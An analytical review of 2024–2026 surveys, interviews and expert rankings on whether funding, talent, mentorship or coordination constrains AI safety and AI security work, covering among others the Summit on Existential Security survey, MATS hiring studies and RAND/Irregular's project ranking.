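The question sets a stopping point, so it comes close to measuring the marginal value of money. The answers show that organisations like these can have plenty of use for funds, even though similar ones had reported a few years earlier that talent was the greater constraint. The threshold is generous, though, because the last dollar would achieve only about half as much as a dollar does now, and a donor might well find a better use for it.

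The attendees rated leadership and strategy as the most valuable skill to recruit over the next five years, with an average of 6.8 out of 7. Management, policy expertise and media experience also scored highly, while technical skills scored lower and philosophical training came last with 3.0. The attendees had been invited to discuss public image and funding, so their preference for leaders and communicators isn't surprising. People who run research teams at AI safety organisations might rate the same skills very differently.

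Rethink Priorities also asked several versions of the question about the value of a hire. Comparing the average answers with those from 2018 shows how much the wording affects the answers.

| What respondents had to put a price on | Junior | Senior |
|---|---|---|
| 2018: losing a recent hire for three years, with nobody else able to employ them | $1,050,000 | $7,400,000 |
| 2024: leaving a role unfilled | $272,000 | $1,450,000 |
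| 2024: hiring the second choice instead of the first | $89,000 | $455,000 |
| 2024: a person with the lifetime impact of a typical hire joining the movement | $2,038,000 | $7,308,000 |

An organisation that loses its first choice can usually still hire its second. The average cost of hiring the second choice instead was less than a tenth of the 2018 figure for both junior and senior staff. Inflation, different organisations and confusion may account for some of the gap, but the main reason is probably that the 2018 question did not allow for a replacement. The smaller figures are therefore a better starting point for estimating what one more good applicant is worth to an organisation.

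The 2024 answers also help explain why organisations that value their staff so highly don't hire more of them. The median value of hiring the second-choice candidate for a junior role, compared with leaving it empty, was about $95,000. Rethink Priorities thinks this may be roughly what it costs to employ that person, including management time and other expenses. If so, an organisation that loses its first choice may do just as well leaving the role empty, even if it says it is short of talent.

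The highest figures are for a person joining the movement, and they include everything that person might do for other employers over a whole career. Taken literally, which seems unwise, they would justify spending $2 million a year on a project that recruited just one typical junior employee per year who would not have joined otherwise. Respondents had 30 minutes for the entire survey, and two attendees said afterwards that they had felt rushed. One of them was especially wary of the sums attached to hires, because such numbers are hard to come up with in minutes. One proposal was for working groups to consider the questions at length before anyone answers, which Rethink Priorities thought would be useful but very costly.

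Another survey from the same year included many more people who do the research themselves. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) covers about 125 alignment researchers who answered a 10-to-15-minute form from the technology company AE Studio. AE Studio offered donations to alignment organisations in exchange for responses, and a group of surveys that included this one raised about $10,000.

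A parallel survey covered the wider effective altruism movement. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* describes the aim as comparing the two groups' demographics, personality traits and views on topics in their fields. These subjects are only loosely related to grants, vacancies and supervision, so the alignment survey is more useful for learning who alignment researchers are and what they believe than for identifying which input limits their work, even though its sample was several times larger than those of the two forum surveys.

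### The survey before the 2026 Summit on Existential Security

The most recent survey covers attendees of the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a small CEA event for leaders and prominent thinkers concerned with human extinction and similar catastrophes. They answered in February 2026, before the event, and 59 let the organisers publish their responses. The median respondent gave a 25 percent chance that humanity would go extinct or permanently lose power before 2100. The median respondent also gave an even chance that by 2033 AI could automate more than 90 percent of the jobs in the 2025 economy.

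One question asked whether the community that works on such risks should direct more or fewer resources to various problems "on the current margin". The scale ran from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). Preventing humans from using AI to take over, for example by setting up a permanent authoritarian state, had the highest average, at +0.78. Making the future better, beyond avoiding disaster, averaged +0.51. Preventing takeover by misaligned AI, the aim of most alignment and control research, averaged −0.14.

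That slightly negative score combines opposing views from respondents with different timelines. Those who expected an even chance of such AI by 2032 leaned towards spending more on misaligned AI, while those who expected it later leaned substantially towards spending less. The best use of money therefore seems to depend partly on a forecast the respondents disagree about. More funding can't remove this uncertainty about prioritisation, and more researchers can't either unless some of them find a way to settle the forecast.

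Respondents could also choose up to three of 14 fields to receive significantly more resources. The top choices were advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and relations between China and the United States. Technical AI safety research came tenth, with 15 percent (about nine of the 58 people who answered). If everyone had made three choices and the votes had been spread evenly, each field would have received 21 percent. Technical research fell below that level, but a few votes would have changed its rank.

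A field can also do badly on this question for reasons mostly unrelated to its importance. Respondents may have passed over technical research because it already receives a lot of money, or because they thought three other fields needed more. Only those who thought it had all the money its current researchers could use would have seen a talent constraint, and the survey doesn't show how many thought this.

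### Where the claim about talent comes from

The best-known statement from the Summit is that talent, rather than funding, is currently the binding constraint on AI safety. It summarises memos that attendees wrote and shared with one another around the event. The published results list it under areas of broad consensus, which makes it look like a survey finding, but the published survey questions did not include a comparison of talent and funding.

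Memos can be better evidence than a rating scale because they leave space for reasons and examples. But the summary doesn't report how many memos discussed the constraint, how many disagreed, or what evidence they gave. People also tend to write memos about things they want to change, and an attendee who thought the balance between money and people was about right had little reason to write about it. The AI model Claude Opus 4.6 wrote most of the published report, and the organisers say they checked all its claims by hand. That check can confirm that memos made a claim, but not how widely attendees shared it.

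The statement is also vague about which people are missing. One survey respondent was more specific, and wanted to recruit experienced people who could found and lead competent organisations and bring others with them. The respondent considered this much more important than recruiting juniors, and thought that most existing AI safety fellowships act as internship programmes for the AI companies. If that is right, a funder could spend a great deal on more fellowships without easing the talent shortage.

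The claim is plausible, given how quickly Coefficient Giving's commitments have grown. But most Summit attendees already had positions in the field, so the memos probably underrepresent people who had failed to find a funder.

### The dispute over the sample and the word "margin"

The published results drew several objections. One critic argued that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a set of views, had them read memos by some of the most prominent people who held those views, and then polled them. The critic said that presenting the answers as agreement among AI safety leaders would mostly amplify views that were already prominent, and guessed that the invited group represented perhaps 30 percent of thinking about AI safety and existential risk. Several widely read memos had also recommended more work on AI-assisted human takeovers, which then received the strongest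 support in the survey.

Others questioned who counted as a leader. One named five groups whose views differ from the organisers' circle, including MIRI, academic machine learning researchers and campaigners for a pause in AI development. The same person doubted that an average over so many attendees, whose influence varied so much, described leaders' views at all. An attendee estimated that about half of the five groups had decent representation. Another reader pointed out that people who expect advanced AI to be far away are less likely to work on AI safety, so the sample probably understates the range of opinion about timelines.

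An organiser agreed that the event selected for certain views, since it was about existential risk. The organiser also accepted that some people had answered after seeing the agenda and the memos, but disputed how much this mattered. Soon after the memo platform opened, the organisers had let attendees vote on which memos to feature, and some of the memos they had initially recommended received fewer votes. The survey was partly a response to existing disagreements about resources, so many attendees would already have thought about these questions. The organiser also believed that many had answered before reading the memos, but acknowledged not having the full data to hand. The organisers could have settled this by using the dates on the responses to compare early answers with late ones.

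The critic also objected to the phrase "on the current margin", and the organiser's reply did not address this objection. Some respondents may have imagined a growing budget and considered which problems deserved more, while others may have imagined a fixed budget, where more for one problem means less for another.

This could explain the result on misaligned AI. For example, all 59 respondents might think that misaligned AI and human takeovers both deserve more money, but that human takeovers should come first. Those who assumed a growing budget would answer "more" for both, while those who assumed a fixed budget would answer "more" for human takeovers and "less" for misaligned AI. If 57 percent assumed a fixed budget, misaligned AI would average −0.14, which is the published figure, even though every respondent thought it deserved more money.

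The comments suggest that at least some respondents had this difficulty. One wrote that all the issues deserved much more support than they received, so their answers focused on which seemed most neglected. Ambiguity can't easily explain the split over timelines, however, unless people who expect advanced AI soon also tend to imagine a growing budget. The disagreement between the two groups is probably real, and it is a more reliable finding than the average for the whole sample.

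## Interviews with organisations that hire safety researchers

Interviews with hiring organisations give more detail on two questions the Summit memos didn't settle: which people are missing and why organisations can't find them. MATS, a programme in which new safety researchers work under an experienced mentor for about three months, has carried out two rounds of these interviews.

### Whom MATS interviewed

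*Talent needs of technical AI safety teams* (2024), by yams (a pseudonym), Jones and colleagues, reports on 31 anonymous interviews from the winter and spring of 2024, each 30 minutes to two hours long. The interviewees included senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders, strategists and policy experts. The interviewers initially set out to check the common claim that a lack of research leaders is what mainly holds the field back. They found some truth in it, mostly for medium-sized organisations, but even there people skills often mattered more than research insight.

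For the second study, John Teichman of MATS conducted 23 interviews in the last quarter of 2025. He spoke to hiring managers, research leads and funders at AI companies, non-profits, for-profit safety firms, think tanks and government bodies. MATS chose these organisations from its own knowledge of the field. More of the interviews concerned technical work than governance. MATS calls the result "a synthesis of interview impressions, not a quantitative study".

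The first study also fits that description. Neither study reports how many people held a particular view, so a shortage could have come up in three interviews or in twenty.

### Iterators, connectors and amplifiers

In the 2024 study, yams and colleagues divide researchers into three types, though they note that experienced people often fit more than one. Iterators run experiments quickly and use each result to design the next, usually within an existing line of research. Connectors link theory with experiments and open up new lines of research. Amplifiers know enough to be useful as researchers but do their best work as managers or communicators.

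| Type | Demand in early 2024 | Demand in late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Iterators | First choice of AI companies, small non-profits and funders of independent research | Still strongly preferred, but expected to matter less as AI runs more of the experiments |
| Connectors | Wanted by few employers | Most technical organisations interviewed expected them to become more valuable within two years |
| Amplifiers | First choice of non-profits with 10 to 30 staff, second choice of AI companies | Growing, especially in governance and policy |

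In 2024, safety teams at AI companies had a backlog of experiments and wanted people to run them. Most small non-profits had formed around one connector's ideas and had little need for a second connector. Those with fewer than ten staff could usually manage themselves, and were generally short of money. At around 20 staff, they began to need managers badly. The bottleneck seems to depend on an organisation's size, and an average over the whole field would hide that difference.

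The change between the two studies is less certain than it looks in the table. The rising demand for connectors is mostly a forecast, and interviewees' forecasts in 2024 conflicted. When a reader asked how well the 2024 study had held up, MATS replied that it had not specifically checked. MATS also now describes connectors as people who create entirely new research paradigms, which is a higher standard than the earlier definition of linking theory with experiments.

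Low demand for connectors may also be a poor measure of their value. One reader of the 2024 study compared asking existing organisations how many connectors they want to asking a company how many CEOs it wants. In *Why I funded PIBBSS*, a post about another research programme, MATS co-director Ryan Kidd argues that the few connectors who succeed usually build organisations or teams around themselves. If so, a new connector could add a great deal to the field without filling a vacancy.

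### How a shortage of supervisors limits hiring

MATS identifies a lack of senior people who can supervise others as the main bottleneck for technical organisations. A senior researcher can guide only a few juniors well, so an organisation with money but no spare supervision hires only people who can choose their own problems and work alone. A weak hire would take up time that its seniors don't have, so it relies heavily on its staff's experience of working with a candidate or on references from researchers they trust. It turns away other applicants who could have done the job with some help. Those applicants then miss the supervised practice that would have made them senior, so seniors are still scarce a few years later.

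This is hard to fix because each employer is behaving sensibly. An organisation that spends two years training a junior researcher pays the whole cost, and a competitor may then hire that person away. But if every employer prefers to hire senior researchers, they mostly move the existing ones between organisations.

Suppose a field has 100 senior researchers who each supervise two juniors, and 20 percent of the juniors become senior each year. The 200 juniors produce 40 new seniors, so the field's capacity to supervise grows by at most 40 percent a year, and by less if any seniors leave. A larger budget doesn't raise this limit, because it doesn't give seniors more hours or make juniors learn faster.

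| Situation | New seniors in the first year |
|---|---|
| 100 seniors with two juniors each, 20 percent of whom advance | 40 |
| Half of the seniors take no juniors | 20 |
| Three juniors each, and supervision stays as good | 60 |
| Three juniors each, but only 13 percent advance | 39 |
| Two juniors each, and 20 seniors join from other fields | 60 |

The last row shows how money could help. A funder could pay enough to attract experienced people from other fields, or pay for research managers to take over some of the supervision that senior researchers do. If money can buy either of these, the limit depends on the budget.

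The tightness of the limit depends on how many juniors a senior can supervise and how quickly juniors become senior, and neither study reports these figures. In a comment on the 2024 study, yams estimated that one manager makes room for 5 to 10 more iterators. If each senior in the example could take five juniors, the number of seniors would double every year and supervision would hardly be a constraint. However, managing staff on an established project probably takes less time than teaching someone to choose good projects, so the lower figure may be closer for training future leaders.

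Headcount rules are also an obstacle. Some large organisations told MATS that they had the capacity to grow but that their internal rules prevented it. AI companies also distinguish safety research from the job of building its results into their products. For that job they mostly choose engineers they already employ, because the work requires years of software experience and can't be learned outside such a company.

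### Why applicants can be plentiful while talent is short

After one year of the example, 40 of the 200 juniors have become senior and 160 remain. The field now has 140 seniors, who can supervise 280 juniors, so there are 120 free places. If 600 able people apply, 480 of them are turned away. Applicants correctly see far more people than jobs, even though employers are desperately short of experienced staff. Training another 600 beginners would raise the number of unsuccessful applicants to 1,080 without adding any supervised researchers.

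Something similar seems to happen in the fellowships through which many people enter the field. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* has a category of "near misses" for applicants who were a good fit but missed out because there weren't enough places. *Industrializing a small field* reports Boyd Kane's argument that fellowships reject over 95 percent of qualified applicants because there are too few mentors. Kane instead proposes research bounties, which people could win without first finding a mentor. The 95 percent figure depends on who counts as qualified, and employers may set that standard much higher than applicants do.

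*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of about three years of published material on hiring, fits the theory less well. It reports that many fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for. If a fellowship has empty places, a lack of capacity can't be why it rejected applicants. Either too few applicants were good enough, or the fellowship failed to recognise those who were.

Kidd told Haimes, host of the podcast *Into AI Safety*, that mentorship is still the main bottleneck. But he also said that 275 people had applied to mentor in one summer programme and that MATS had to reject about 80 percent of them. He estimated that at least 100 of those rejected met MATS's standard, and said he had passed their names to other programmes.

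These statements are compatible if many people can supervise a three-month project but few can offer a junior researcher a job and several years of guidance. But if qualified mentors are willing to take on more people and lack only the money for salaries, part of the apparent talent constraint is a funding constraint.

### Research taste

Employers find research taste the hardest skill to obtain. MATS defines it as the ability to find promising directions, scope projects sensibly and set priorities without constant guidance.

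Research taste connects the shortage of people to uncertainty about what to prioritise. In the earlier example with 40 projects, raising the share of useful projects from a quarter to a half achieved as much as doubling the number of supervisors. A leader with good taste raises that share for their own team. A survey that offers "lack of talent" and "lack of direction" as separate answers would therefore split the votes of people who all mean that too few researchers know what is worth doing.

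Employers have difficulty recognising research taste. They can test in an afternoon whether someone writes good code, but it may take years to learn whether a research direction reduced any risk. They therefore rely on the judgement of established researchers, who may be identifying real ability or may prefer people who agree with them. The 2024 study by yams and colleagues contains some sign of this preference. They found that even a highly respected connector might not suit an organisation whose leaders disagreed with that person's ideas, and that funders of independent researchers wanted more proposals in a few established directions.

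Haimes asked Kidd about a friend's objection that the field was training too many iterators and too few people with new ideas. Kidd replied that a good iterator has strong research taste and tests original hypotheses within an established approach, as he had done as a doctoral student in physics. He said that people who run research groups tell him they have more ideas than staff to test them. He answered critics who think all the current ideas are hopeless by asking how they would recognise a good one.

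His reply is reasonable if programmes do produce iterators with research taste, but Haimes had worked with one or two MATS alumni who were technically strong and weaker at forming and testing hypotheses rigorously. Kidd accepted that MATS sometimes selects the wrong people, and said that selection has more impact than training in a programme like his. The 2024 study also states that choosing applicants who are already 90 percent of the way there is more reliable than training even a fast learner from scratch. If so, expanding such programmes will ease the shortage only while they can find more people who already have most of the skill.

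### AI coding tools and the demand for juniors

Some teams at AI companies told MATS that their way of working had completely changed within three years, and that they were moving towards AI agents that build whole features by themselves. Senior engineers got much more out of these tools than juniors because they noticed when the generated code was badly designed and could correct it. Juniors often accepted the bad design, leaving tangled code that someone had to rewrite.

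Interviewees expected demand to fall within two to five years for juniors who mainly carry out technical tasks, and to rise for judgement, research taste and the ability to direct AI systems. Coding tools have improved a good deal since the interviews, so the change may come sooner.

If this happens, it could speed up research but worsen the shortage of supervisors. Suppose each senior in the example replaces one of two juniors with AI agents. The field may get more done that year, but it will produce 20 new seniors instead of 40. No single organisation has much reason to worry about this, because the missing seniors would mostly have worked elsewhere.

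AI tools could also have the opposite effect, by giving juniors some of the feedback they now need a senior for, or by taking over enough routine work that seniors have more time to teach. If 30 percent of juniors became senior each year instead of 20 percent, the field would gain 60 new seniors. The interviews don't show which effect is larger. The complaint about tangled code also seems more relevant to large shared codebases than to small experiments whose code nobody will use again.

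### Objections to the MATS account

MATS has a stake in these findings. It trains researchers and helps to place them, so it could benefit from a report that the field needs more mentoring and better-prepared recruits. In both studies, MATS asks for donations at the end and thanks the funders that pay for its work, including Coefficient Giving. Funders were also among the people interviewed in both rounds.

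The links go beyond funding. Kidd told Haimes that in its early years MATS studied how Open Philanthropy made its funding decisions and based its choice of mentors on the experts the funder consulted. He denied that funding determines the choice of mentors, and said that the funder has trusted MATS to make that choice itself for at least two and a half years. But if overlapping groups of experts influence who gets grants, who becomes a mentor and whose references employers trust, then agreement among the 23 interviewees is weaker evidence than it would be if they had no such ties.

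Some findings are inconvenient for MATS, which makes them more credible. Employers told MATS that three months is often too short to distinguish independent researchers from those who do well only under close supervision. Some suggested four-week work trials instead, which could assess four or five times as many candidates but would produce less research.

Another objection is that employers may define jobs badly. MATS mostly interviewed people who were doing the hiring, and nobody asked rejected applicants for their views. A post can stay vacant because suitable people don't exist, or because the employer wants several rare qualities in one person. In a comment on the 2024 study, a member of Anthropic's interpretability team said managers were the team's most important hire. The team wanted someone who had research or engineering experience, managed both people and projects well, and was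 enthusiastic about the team's research. In reply, yams predicted that Anthropic would relax these requirements if the shortage became serious, as Google DeepMind had done by separating people managers from research leads. Dividing the job this way could reduce a talent shortage without training anyone.

Employers may also be looking in the wrong places. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* claims that almost no pools of people with fieldbuilding experience exist outside AI safety. When a reader questioned this, the review's author replied that such people exist but are hard to find, because they have no shared community and their job titles rarely mention fieldbuilding. Another reader still found the claim astounding and pointed to the tens of thousands of people who do similar work in environmental, labour and religious movements. This sounds more like a recruitment problem than a lack of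 talent, though newcomers would still need to learn a lot about AI safety.

Another objection is that training programmes favour researchers over the managers and operations staff who would let organisations take on more of them. After the 2024 study, MATS decided to weight its intake towards iterators because they were relatively easy to identify, train and place, although growing non-profits wanted amplifiers most. According to yams and colleagues, one justification was that people can learn management in ordinary jobs. But they also found that too few amplifiers were arriving from other fields to meet demand, and Kidd later told Haimes that the field still had no good process for training amplifiers.

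Status may also contribute to this. Kidd said that people's faces had fallen when some of his operations staff described their jobs at an AI safety office. A researcher who would make an excellent manager has little reason to switch if the new job brings less respect. Research managers can be very useful without being great researchers, so the field may be losing supervision capacity that it could gain by promoting them.

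### What nobody has measured

The 2026 review draws heavily on the MATS studies and on Kidd's other writing, so its agreement with them adds little independent evidence. Its author, who had been in the field for four months, warns about this reliance and says that much of the material is old or anecdotal.

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* found no systematic data on whether the field has too few leaders. The author suspects that it does, but notes that outsiders may not see the shortage, because a researcher sometimes becomes a manager out of duty when nobody suitable applies. The field then loses a researcher, and the shortage doesn't appear in a count of open posts. The author found no solid evidence of a shortage of founders, and thought it possible that there are enough of them but too little support.

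There is also almost no public information about hiring needs at governance organisations, or at funders other than Coefficient Giving. The most recent good estimate the author could find of how many people work in the field dates from 2023. Without a current figure, nobody can say how fast the workforce is growing or whether the number of senior staff is keeping up.

MATS reports that 80 percent of participants from before 2025 went on to work on AI safety and 10 percent founded organisations in the field. These figures don't show how many participants now supervise others, or how many would have done so without the programme. To test the supervision theory, someone would need to ask senior researchers how many juniors they supervise and how many more they could take, and then follow the juniors for several years to see who becomes a supervisor.

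## Expert surveys and rankings on AI security in 2026

The employers that MATS interviewed mainly described a shortage of people. Three exercises published between July and September 2026 consulted security and policy specialists, who complained more about institutions. Their answers point to another possible bottleneck, a lack of coordination or institutional capacity. Work may stall even when money and skilled people are available, because nobody gets several organisations to act together or a government to make a decision.

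For example, if five AI companies each detect one new method of attack a month and all share what they find, each learns about five methods. But a company that shares alone admits to a breach and learns nothing in return, so all five may wait for the others to go first. A grant to one company wouldn't change this, but a grant for a trusted body that collects reports from all five might, so funding can sometimes help solve even a coordination problem.

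### How RAND and Irregular scored 68 projects

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranks 68 projects for protecting AI systems and for dealing with how AI changes cyberattacks. Most of its twelve authors work at RAND, a US research organisation, or at Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models for developers and governments.

More than 20 experts contributed, but they didn't all answer the same questions. Five of the 30 people invited gave early interviews, which helped produce a first list of 60 projects. Fourteen people then attended a workshop, where they added ideas and rated the importance of each project from 1 to 5. Seven of them came from industry, four from government and three from civil society. Another seven experts rated how much effort each project would take. Finally, two researchers searched for existing efforts large enough to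 make substantial progress, which excluded smaller ones such as student projects.

Gekker and colleagues combined the results in one formula:

cost-effectiveness = mean importance ÷ (mean effort × (existing efforts + 1))

They define "cost" to include organisational complexity and the need for coordination as well as money, so a high score doesn't mean that a project offers good value per dollar. The workshop wasn't about bottlenecks in security research, so its evidence on them is indirect and comes mostly from which projects looked difficult.

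The last part of the formula divides a project's value equally among the groups working on it, so a fourth group joining three others gets credit for a quarter of the value. This is an average, and the fourth group's marginal value may be very different. It adds hardly anything if the first three have nearly finished, but a great deal if they have all failed for lack of something it has.

| Rank | Most important | Most cost-effective |
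|---|---|---|
| 1 | National strategy to deter theft or sabotage of AI | Hub of AI security resources |
| 2 | Sharing of threat information and incident reports | Specifications for top-tier red-teaming |
| 3 | Permission frameworks for AI agents | Incident response plans |
| 4 | Confidential computing | Risk management framework for AI agents |
| 5 | AI that writes more secure code | Analysis of how AI could attack the computers it runs on |
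| 6 | Public-private partnerships | Sharing of threat information and incident reports |
| 7 | Assessment and auditing protocols | AI security standards |
| 8 | Tamper-proof hardware for model weights | Analysis of how AI capabilities affect society |
| 9 | Formal verification of security properties | Standard terminology |
| 10 | Risk management framework for AI agents | Government background checks for sensitive staff |

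In red-teaming, specialists attack a system to find its weaknesses before an enemy does. Only information sharing and the risk management framework appear in both lists.

The cost-effectiveness list seems to leave out assessment and auditing protocols, which scored 1.74, second only to the resource hub. The paper's discussion includes them among the most cost-effective opportunities, but in the published list the hub is followed by red-teaming specifications, which scored 1.27. Including the protocols would move background checks down to 11th.

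### Why shared resources beat more important projects

The formula calculates a project's cost-effectiveness by dividing its importance by a number that rises with effort and with the number of existing efforts.

| Project | Importance | Cost-effectiveness | Effort × (existing efforts + 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resource hub | 8.75 | 2.29 | about 4 |
| Assessment and auditing protocols | 36.83 | 1.74 | about 21 |
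| Red-teaming specifications | 18.00 | 1.27 | about 14 |
| National deterrence strategy | 46.89 | 0.18 | about 260 |
| Government intelligence shared with AI companies | 46.75 | 0.14 | about 330 |
| Permission frameworks for AI agents | 46.00 | 0.03 | about 1,500 |

Importance scores in this table vary by a factor of about five, while the cost-effectiveness scores in the last column vary by a factor of about 400. The cost-effectiveness ranking therefore mostly reflects how easy a project is and how few people are already working on it.

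Shared resources do well on both counts. A small team can collect and publish guidance on AI security without anyone's permission, and every organisation can then use it. A few specialists can also draft an auditing protocol, which would help everyone who currently has to invent their own. But drafting a protocol is easier than getting companies to let auditors in, and the protocol brings little security until they do.

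A deterrence strategy would need agreement among the National Security Council, the intelligence agencies, and the State, Treasury, Commerce and Defense Departments. According to Gekker and colleagues, no office is responsible for extending existing deterrence policy to AI. Researchers outside government could help prepare, for instance by studying which responses to a theft of model weights would be legal, but only senior officials can commit the United States to a response. Sharing classified intelligence with AI companies also requires a government decision. Public-private partnerships are meant to pay for protections that no company could justify commercially.

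Only some of the most important work needs governments. Three of the ten most important entries (deterrence, information sharing and partnerships) depend mainly on governments or on agreement among many organisations, and most of the others are engineering or technical standards. Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities* (2026) describes the most important items as a mix of large-scale institutional action and deep technical research, and says no single actor can take them all on. Confidential computing, for example, seems difficult for mostly technical reasons. Permission frameworks have the lowest cost-effectiveness in the table, but the combined score doesn't show whether this is because they are hard to develop or because many groups are working on them.

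### How much one rating could change the lists

Before averaging the importance ratings, Gekker and colleagues converted the five-point scale to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, to match the descriptions given to participants. A rating of 5 therefore counts ten times as much as a 4. This may be realistic if a few projects matter far more than the rest, but it gives a few enthusiasts a lot of influence. If two people in a group of ten rate a project 5 and the other eight rate it 1, it averages 12, which is higher than the 10 it would get if all ten rated it 4.

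The published averages and standard deviations are detailed enough to work out some of the original ratings. Of the twelve people who rated the resource hub, one gave it a 5, one a 4, five a 3, four a 2 and one a 1. If the person who gave it a 5 had given it a 4, the hub's importance would have fallen from 8.75 to 1.25 and its cost-effectiveness from 2.29 to about 0.33. It would then have ranked 11th at best instead of first.

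The top of the importance list is also fragile. Nine people rated the deterrence strategy, and four gave it a 5. If one of those four had chosen 4, the strategy would have dropped from first to sixth. It averaged 4.00 on the original scale, below the 4.25 for permission frameworks, which ranked third. The general pattern is more reliable than the order, because one rating could not reverse the large gap in difficulty between writing shared guidance and changing national policy.

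A possible conflict of interest is another reason for some caution. Irregular sells red-teaming, assessments and audits, and a disclosure in the paper says that several of the paper's recommendations could expand that market. Irregular's researchers also helped design the interviews and the workshop. RAND had independent reviewers look for features of the method that could favour the authors, but a funder should probably still want a second opinion on red-teaming specifications before treating them as one of the best opportunities in the field.

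### Research that falls between two groups of funders

The Paris Peace Forum, which organises an annual meeting on international cooperation, and the French AI safety centre CeSIA studied a narrower problem in *Unlocking Public-Interest Research on Cyber-Capable AI*, a white paper published in July 2026. The study is part of INTAiC, a network the Forum launched to improve the evidence on how attackers could use AI. It draws on a consultation of researchers and funders in ten countries and a roundtable held in Paris in February. The paper quotes respondents from Switzerland, France, Türkiye and the United States, but does not report how many people were consulted or what share mentioned each problem.

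Unlike the RAND and Irregular workshop, the consultation directly asked researchers in AI safety and in cybersecurity what holds back serious work where their fields meet. The white paper groups their answers into five obstacles.

| Obstacle | What happens | Could money alone remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| No shared way to model threats | Cybersecurity specialists reason from past incidents, AI safety researchers from abilities that models may soon have | No, since the two groups would have to agree |
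| Tests that others can't reproduce | Results from different teams are hard to compare or verify | Partly, since teams would have to adopt common tests |
| Access to models at the developer's discretion | A company can refuse or withdraw access | No |
| Too little computing power | Teams with small budgets underestimate what a model can do | Yes |
| Few careers for people who know both fields | AI companies pay more, while funders and journals reward specialists | Partly |

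A shortage of computing power affects the results of research as well as the amount. A model often does better in cyber tests when the tester can afford to let it work for longer, so a team that runs out of money may report that the model can't do something that a criminal with a larger budget could get it to do.

The consultation gives less support to the idea that researchers don't know what to study. One independent researcher in Switzerland said that people broadly know what needs studying but lack the shared infrastructure to do it comparably and safely. This is only one person's view, and the network's next step is a joint list of research priorities, which suggests that its leaders think the direction still needs some work.

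The Paris Peace Forum argues that the main constraint is how funders distribute money rather than how much they give. Philanthropies that support AI safety seldom fund cybersecurity, and cybersecurity programmes seldom cover advanced AI. Many public programmes don't fill the gap either. The German and Japanese AI institutes evaluate models but don't pay for outside research. Italy has earmarked up to €1 billion for AI and cybersecurity, but the money goes to companies through venture capital.

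Respondents described being caught between the standards of two kinds of funder. If a team proposed to measure how much a new model would help someone attack a hospital, one funder could reject the proposal as too applied for research funding, and the other as too immature for practical use. The team could then go unfunded even if both funders had plenty of money. Respondents also said that reviewers often lacked the expertise to judge work that crosses the two fields. The white paper cites a 2016 study by Bromham, Dinnage and Hua, which found that interdisciplinary proposals generally succeed less often.

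Slow decisions make this worse. A representative of a US philanthropy said five months from a call for proposals to payment was probably the best case, with board approval and payments to foreign organisations as the main delays. The white paper cites a UK AI Security Institute estimate that, in early 2026, the length of cyber tasks the best models could complete alone was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, the models could complete tasks about twice as long by the time the grant arrived. Some respondents said their threat scenarios had become obsolete while they were still preparing the project.

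### How far this is a coordination problem

Some of these obstacles need joint action. A shared test is useful only if many teams adopt it, so a funder that pays for another test alone may add to the fragmentation. Dependence on a few funders is also a risk, which those funders could reduce by working together. When FTX collapsed in 2022, the fund it financed had committed about $30 million to AI safety projects, and its grantees suddenly lost their support because no other funder was ready to take over.

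A single foundation could address other obstacles without an agreement among funders, by appointing reviewers from both fields, approving small grants without a board meeting and paying for computing power. The Volkswagen Foundation, for example, has tried choosing by lot among applications that pass a quality threshold. The Hewlett Foundation's five-year, $100 million programme, announced in July 2026, makes protecting critical infrastructure from AI-enabled threats a core priority. If the programme funds research on the subject, it could relieve part of the shortage by itself.

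The distinction between how much money there is and how it is distributed is also less sharp than it appears in the white paper. According to the paper, almost none of the philanthropic money for AI safety and security reaches research on AI-enabled cyberattacks. Researchers in that area are short of money, even if the field as a whole is not. Either redirecting existing grants to them or adding new money reserved for them would help.

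According to the paper's best-known figure, about $1 goes to philanthropically funded safety and security research for every $400 invested each year in advancing AI. An endnote gives the amounts as about $200 million and hundreds of billions of dollars, which would make the ratio at least 1,000 to 1. The $200 million also looks too low, because Coefficient Giving alone committed well over that to the field in 2025. The ratio leaves out what AI companies spend on their own safety and security teams. Even an accurate ratio wouldn't show what another dollar would achieve.

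The organisers have a stake in the answer, because INTAiC would provide the coordination they say is missing. They invite funders and researchers to join it and plan to present the first results at the Paris Peace Forum in November 2026. The quotations make the problem believable, but a list of rejected proposals with the reviewers' reasons would be much stronger evidence of how often neither group of funders supports a good project.

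### What 111 national security professionals named as gaps

*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank. IST invited 350 people and received 111 complete responses (about 32 percent). It found the invitees through professional networks and recommendations from other participants, and offered them $150 each. The Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists agree it can be safe, supported the survey.

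These respondents are very different from those in most of the earlier surveys. Of the 111, 87 percent had worked for the US government, 55 percent had expertise in technology or technology policy, and only 16 percent had expertise in cybersecurity. They know a lot about how governments respond to threats, but most probably can't judge what limits a research laboratory. People who worry about AI may also have been more likely to be invited and to reply. The foreword suggests that the sample size was meant to keep the group from being "overly biased in either direction", but a larger sample doesn't prevent this kind of selection effect.

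IST asked respondents to choose the most significant gaps in defending against AI threats. The leading answers were:

- speed of response (59 percent)
- legal and regulatory frameworks (48 percent)
- coordination between the public and private sectors (38 percent)

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues interpret these gaps as institutional rather than technical. That seems right for the second and third, but a slow response can have several causes. An agency may wait weeks for a lawyer's approval, which is an institutional problem. It may also have nobody who understands the attack, which is a shortage of skills, or lack software that detects the attack in time, which may take money or research to fix. Most respondents recognise that response is slow, but their answers reveal little about why.

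The survey's statement about a bottleneck is even weaker evidence. According to the report, respondents stressed that the difficulty is deploying cyber defence at scale, and that the technology itself is not the bottleneck. This comes from open answers to a question about gaps in the national security community's understanding of AI. IST attributes the points in that part of the report to "several respondents" and doesn't say how many raised this one. As with the five comments about talent in the IAPS survey, it is unknown how many would have agreed if asked directly.

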